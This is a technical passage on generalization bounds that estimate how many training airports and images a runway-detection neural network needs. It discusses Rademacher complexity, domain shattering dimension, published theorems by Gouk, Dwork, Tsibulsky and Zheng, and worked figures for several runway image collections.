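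R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit noise. To compute it, one gives each training example a random plus or minus sign and looks for the network in the class whose errors fall on the plus examples and avoid the minus ones. A class with one network scores zero, because its errors don't depend on the signs. A class that can produce any pattern of errors scores about one half. The bound includes twice this score, so such a class adds about 100 percentage points and makes the bound vacuous.

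R_Km uses all the training images and, for most classes, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(Km), so adding images from the same airports reduces it. R_K uses only K examples, one per airport, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. It measures how far the class could have memorised the training airports themselves, and adding images from those airports doesn't change it.

One square root allows for an unlucky sample of images, and the other for an unlucky sample of airports. Neither depends on the network, so anyone can calculate them. The table gives their values at 95% confidence, treating each collection as training data with independent images.

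| Collection | Airports | Images | Allowance for images (points) | Allowance for airports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daedalean | 14 | 200,000 | 1.0 | 119 |
| Airbus | 95 | 6,730 | 5.4 | 46 |
| LARD 2.0 | 260 | 110,000 | 1.3 | 28 |

Further flights to Daedalean's 14 airports would shrink the 1.0 but leave the airport allowance at 119 points. Reducing that allowance to 5 points would take about 7,900 airports, and the complexity term R_K would still have to be added. These figures are worse than those for a finished network because of the factor of 3, which comes from measuring complexity on the training sample itself.

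The high-probability bound in the 2024 revision by Gouk and colleagues can't be right, because its only allowance for an unlucky sample shrinks with the total number of images. For a single fixed network the complexity terms vanish, so with 200,000 images the bound would put the true error within 1.6 percentage points of the measured error, at 95% confidence. But if a network always fails at 10% of airports and never fails at the rest, 14 random airports have a 23% chance of including none of the bad ones. The developer would then measure zero error when the true error is 10%. The proof bounds the gap between sampled and unsampled airports only on average over possible samples, but the final result requires that bound to hold for nearly every sample. The paper's results about averages don't have this flaw.

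### Whether a cleverer training method would need fewer airports

One of those results bounds the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained network does at new airports than the best network in its class. Gouk and colleagues show that with plain training the excess risk shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(Km) + 1/√K. They also prove that no training method can improve on that rate in the worst case, which may explain why no specialised method beat plain training by more than a point in the DomainBed tests.

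The proof assumes that identical images have the same correct answer at every airport, so airports differ only in which images they produce. Runway corners fit this assumption well, since their positions in an image depend only on the image.

They add the rule of thumb that a model class needs roughly as many domains to learn across domains as it needs examples for ordinary learning. If a network takes 10,000 independent images to learn one airport well, it may take something like 10,000 airports to learn airports in general.

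Unlimited images from each domain don't remove the need for many domains. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang) constructs cases in which coming within ε of the best possible error takes a number of domains proportional to 1/ε², even when the learner knows everything about each training domain. Halving the excess error then takes four times as many domains. These cases are harder than runway perception, because the correct answer for the same input can change from one domain to the next.

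They also tested Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits in which a single number defines each domain, so they could generate as many domains as they liked. Plain training reached 67.0% accuracy on an unseen domain after 4 training domains, 72.3% after 10, 73.9% after 48 and 74.4% after 192. The ceiling is 75% because a quarter of the labels are randomly flipped. Most of the gain came from the first ten domains, but airports differ in far more than one number, so runway accuracy would probably rise more slowly as training airports are added.

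Li and colleagues conclude from the extra complexity term that a developer who cares about new domains should use a simpler model than one who cares only about familiar domains, and should set its complexity by leaving whole domains out of training. Their experiments with simple models on fixed image features support this, contrary to the DomainBed results on choosing settings. Balduzzi and colleagues also recommend simplifying their network.

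### Most airports instead of the average

Dwork and colleagues judge training by the same pass-or-fail standard that the 59-airport test applies to a finished network. With probability at least 1 − δ, training should produce a network whose error rate is at most τ at all but a share γ of airports.

Plain training can miss this goal even with unlimited data. Suppose the class contains only two networks. One has an error rate of 30% everywhere, and the other is perfect at half the airports and wrong half the time at the rest. Plain training picks the second because its average error rate is lower, at 25%. If τ is 35%, the first network passes at every airport and the second fails at half of them. Dwork and colleagues instead choose the network with the lowest error rate at its worst training airport.

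The result assumes that at least one network in the class has an error rate of no more than about τ − α at every airport. Here τ is the highest error rate the developer will accept, and α is the margin between that rate and the best network's. The result assumes nothing about how airports resemble one another.

Their measure of freedom is the domain shattering dimension, written G here. With τ = 5% and α = 2%, a network clearly passes at an airport if its error rate there is below 3%, and fails if it is above 5%. The class shatters a pair of airports, say, Sebastian and Brno, if it contains a network that clearly passes at both, one that fails at both, one that passes only at Sebastian and one that passes only at Brno. To shatter ten airports, the class needs a network for each of the 1,024 combinations of passing and failing. G is the size of the largest set of airports that the class can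 shatter.

A large G is dangerous because the class then contains networks that pass at the airports the developer happened to visit and fail at the ones nearby on the list. If G is small, the networks can produce only a limited number of pass-and-fail patterns on any set of airports, and that number takes the place of M in the earlier calculation. With K training airports, Dwork and colleagues prove that the share of failed airports is at most of the order

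$$\gamma \ \lesssim\ \frac{G\,\log^2 K + \log(1/\delta)}{K}$$

They also prove that no training method can guarantee a share smaller than about (G + log(1/δ))/K. The two results match up to the log²K factor, though not exactly, because the lower bound applies to a slightly stricter error threshold and sometimes requires adding a few artificial domains to the family.

If G = 10 and γ = 5%, the developer needs about G/γ = 200 training airports, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is twice as many as Airbus used and 14 times as many as Daedalean had.

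The ignored factors matter, though. The lower bound, with the constant from its proof, shows that only 13 airports are necessary. The upper bound, with its squared logarithm restored and its unknown constant set to 1, gives about 20,000 as sufficient. The theory therefore reliably shows that the requirement grows in proportion to G and to 1/γ, but it gives only a rough idea of how many airports are required.

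### How large the dimension can get

The formula requires a value for G, which Dwork and colleagues say is generally difficult to compute. They relate G to the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of images that a class can label in every possible way. For a margin α, G is at most of the order d·log(1/α), and some classes reach that limit.

Their proof of the second part uses simple threshold classifiers, which label a number x yes if it is at least the threshold and no otherwise. These have a VC dimension of 1, since no threshold can label a small number yes and a larger one no. In one possible domain, half the examples have x = 0, and 90% of those are labeled no. The other half are split equally among x = 1, 2 and 3, which are labeled yes, no and yes respectively. A threshold of 1 or 3 gives an error rate of 22%, while a threshold of 2 gives 38%.

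When x can take more values, a domain's error rate can rise and fall many times as the threshold moves. The error rates of several domains can do this at different speeds, like the digits of a binary counter, so that every combination of passes and failures occurs at some threshold. The more swings there are, the smaller they get. For τ = 30%, this construction shatters 4 domains when α is 1% and 7 when α is 0.1%.

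Tsibulsky and colleagues study classifiers that output a set of possible labels and fail in a domain if they leave out the correct label too often. They prove that if nothing limits how domains differ, even linear classifiers with two or more inputs can shatter any number of domains, so no number of training domains is enough for this type of guarantee. The margin explains the apparent contradiction with d·log(1/α). Their definition has no margin, and in their construction the gap between passing and failing roughly halves with each added domain. As α shrinks towards zero, d·log(1/α) also grows without limit.

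If domains share a structure, the dimension becomes finite again. Tsibulsky and colleagues show this for Gaussian inputs whose distribution has the same shape in every domain, up to a scale factor. A linear classifier with p inputs can then shatter at most p + 1 domains for each label. Nobody has a comparable description of how runway images vary between airports.

For a deep network, the general limit requires an impractical number of airports. The VC dimension of such networks is typically at least as large as the number of parameters. With 2.25 million parameters and α at 1%, d·ln(1/α) is about 10 million, and a γ of 5% would require about 200 million training airports. This is an upper limit on the dimension. The true value could be far smaller, though the theory doesn't specify by how much, because a network that can label images in every possible way may still be unable to pass and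 fail at airports in every possible way.

### When airports are alike

The requirement collapses if airports resemble one another closely enough. Let Δ be the largest difference between any two airports in the error rate of any network in the class. Gouk and colleagues prove that Δ can then replace both airport terms in the bound:

$$E_{\text{new}}(f) \le E_{\text{meas}}(f) + 2R_{Km} + \Delta + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2Km}}$$

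Every remaining term except Δ shrinks as the number of images grows, so the theorem supports counting images when Δ is small. If Δ were 2 points, Daedalean's 14 airports would be plenty, and every image left after thinning its 200,000 to independent ones would count in full.

The condition is much stronger than it sounds, because it covers every network in the class, including ones that training would never produce. A flexible class contains networks that work at Sebastian and nowhere else, so its Δ is close to 100 points. The developer can't use the training data to discard those networks and then claim the smaller Δ for the rest. A smaller Δ has to come from the design, for example an architecture whose output doesn't change with image brightness.

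Gouk and colleagues also consider airports that contain the same kinds of image in different proportions. Suppose one airport has 70% clear, 20% hazy and 10% dark images, and another has 50%, 30% and 20%. The two distributions then differ by at most half the sum of the differences in these proportions, or 20 points. This guarantees that Δ is at most 20 points for any network, which is better than a bound of 100 points but too large for landing an aircraft.

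They find the best result for domains that share every possible image. If any image a camera could capture at one airport could also occur at every other, with probabilities that differ by at most a fixed factor, then a network with no training errors on enough images from a single airport will do well at all of them. Full camera frames don't meet this condition, since a view of the hills around Brno will never appear at an airport in Florida.

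Dwork and colleagues need less because they compare two airports using only the networks that meet the limit τ at one of them, and ask whether those networks do about equally well at the other. If the airports fall into N types, with little difference inside each type, then G is at most N. With one type, a single training airport is enough, because a network that clearly passes there passes everywhere. If the 54 combinations of runway width, length and terrain from the coverage example captured all the differences that matter, γ = 5% would require roughly 1,100 training airports, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

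That figure allows for some types being much more common than others. With ten equally common types, 51 randomly chosen airports would include every type with 95% confidence. A developer who knew the types in advance could cover them with ten airports, one of each type.

### How many images each airport must supply

The results so far mostly assume that the developer knows each network's error rate at each training airport. Dwork and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of d/ε² images per airport to learn these rates to within ε for all networks at once.

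Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, asks how this requirement changes with the number of domains. In the notation used here, the answer has the form

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{C_1}{K} + C_2$$

where C₁ depends on the target error and the confidence level, and C₂ depends on the target error and the VC dimension. More training airports reduce the images needed from each, but never below C₂. With the illustrative values in the paper and a target of 0.05, C₁ is about 3,700 and C₂ is 100. Each airport would have to supply about 360 images if there were 14 airports, 140 if there were 95 and 110 if there were 260.

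By those numbers, Daedalean's 14,000 images per airport are far more than enough, and Airbus's 70 are too few. But the illustration assumes a very simple model. C₂ grows in proportion to the VC dimension, so for a network with millions of parameters it would be hundreds of millions of images per airport.

The result also has weaker foundations than the others. Zheng takes an inequality for a model fixed in advance and applies it to a model chosen from the data, a mistake that complexity terms are meant to prevent. Zheng reports no experiments and leaves them to other researchers. The floor is still believable qualitatively, because one image from each of a million airports would not show whether a network is reliable at any one of them.

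Zheng's bound for new domains has a separate term for the mismatch between the training domains and the new ones. Collecting more images or more airports isn't guaranteed to shrink this term, and nobody can calculate it without knowing the new domains. In the paper's example the term is 0.42, so the predicted error stays above 42 points however much data the developer collects. The formula for m can therefore help a developer decide how to divide a collection effort, but it can't show that a network will work at an airport unlike those in the collection.

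### What standard runway markings justify

In the theorems, the similarity of two airports depends on how networks perform at them, and a network doesn't have to use the runway markings. It can pass at Lisbon by recognising the coastline. If the class contains such networks, Lisbon and Hamad International are far apart by this measure, even with identical markings. Standardised markings therefore don't imply that G is small.

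Standard markings do support the other assumption, that some network in the class works at every airport. A network that relies only on the threshold, edges and corners should find them anywhere the paint is fresh. Training still has to pick that network over ones that have memorised places, and the larger errors on Daedalean's excluded runways suggest that training didn't fully succeed. The standards also define different markings for different runway uses and don't fix terrain, lighting or wear, so even a network that used only the paint would have to handle more than one type of airport.

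A developer can make the similarity assumption more plausible by limiting what the network can learn. Cropping the image to the runway removes most of the surrounding scenery, such as coastline. Altering the colours and backgrounds of training images discourages the network from memorising scenery but doesn't prevent it. A stricter option is to freeze a network trained on unrelated images and train only a small final layer on runways.

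Even a yes-or-no classifier with ten frozen inputs could need more training airports than any of the runway collections has. Its VC dimension is 11, and with α at 1%, its domain shattering dimension could be about 50. Setting γ = 5% would then require some 1,000 training airports. A final layer this small also might not find runways well.

Dwork and colleagues leave open whether unlabelled data from a new domain could lower the requirement if the system is allowed to adapt before use. For runways, an aircraft would record a few approaches to an unfamiliar airport, flown by a pilot who ignores the system, and the software would adapt to those images without anyone marking the runway corners. The developer would then have to show that the adaptation is safe at airports where nobody has checked the system's output.
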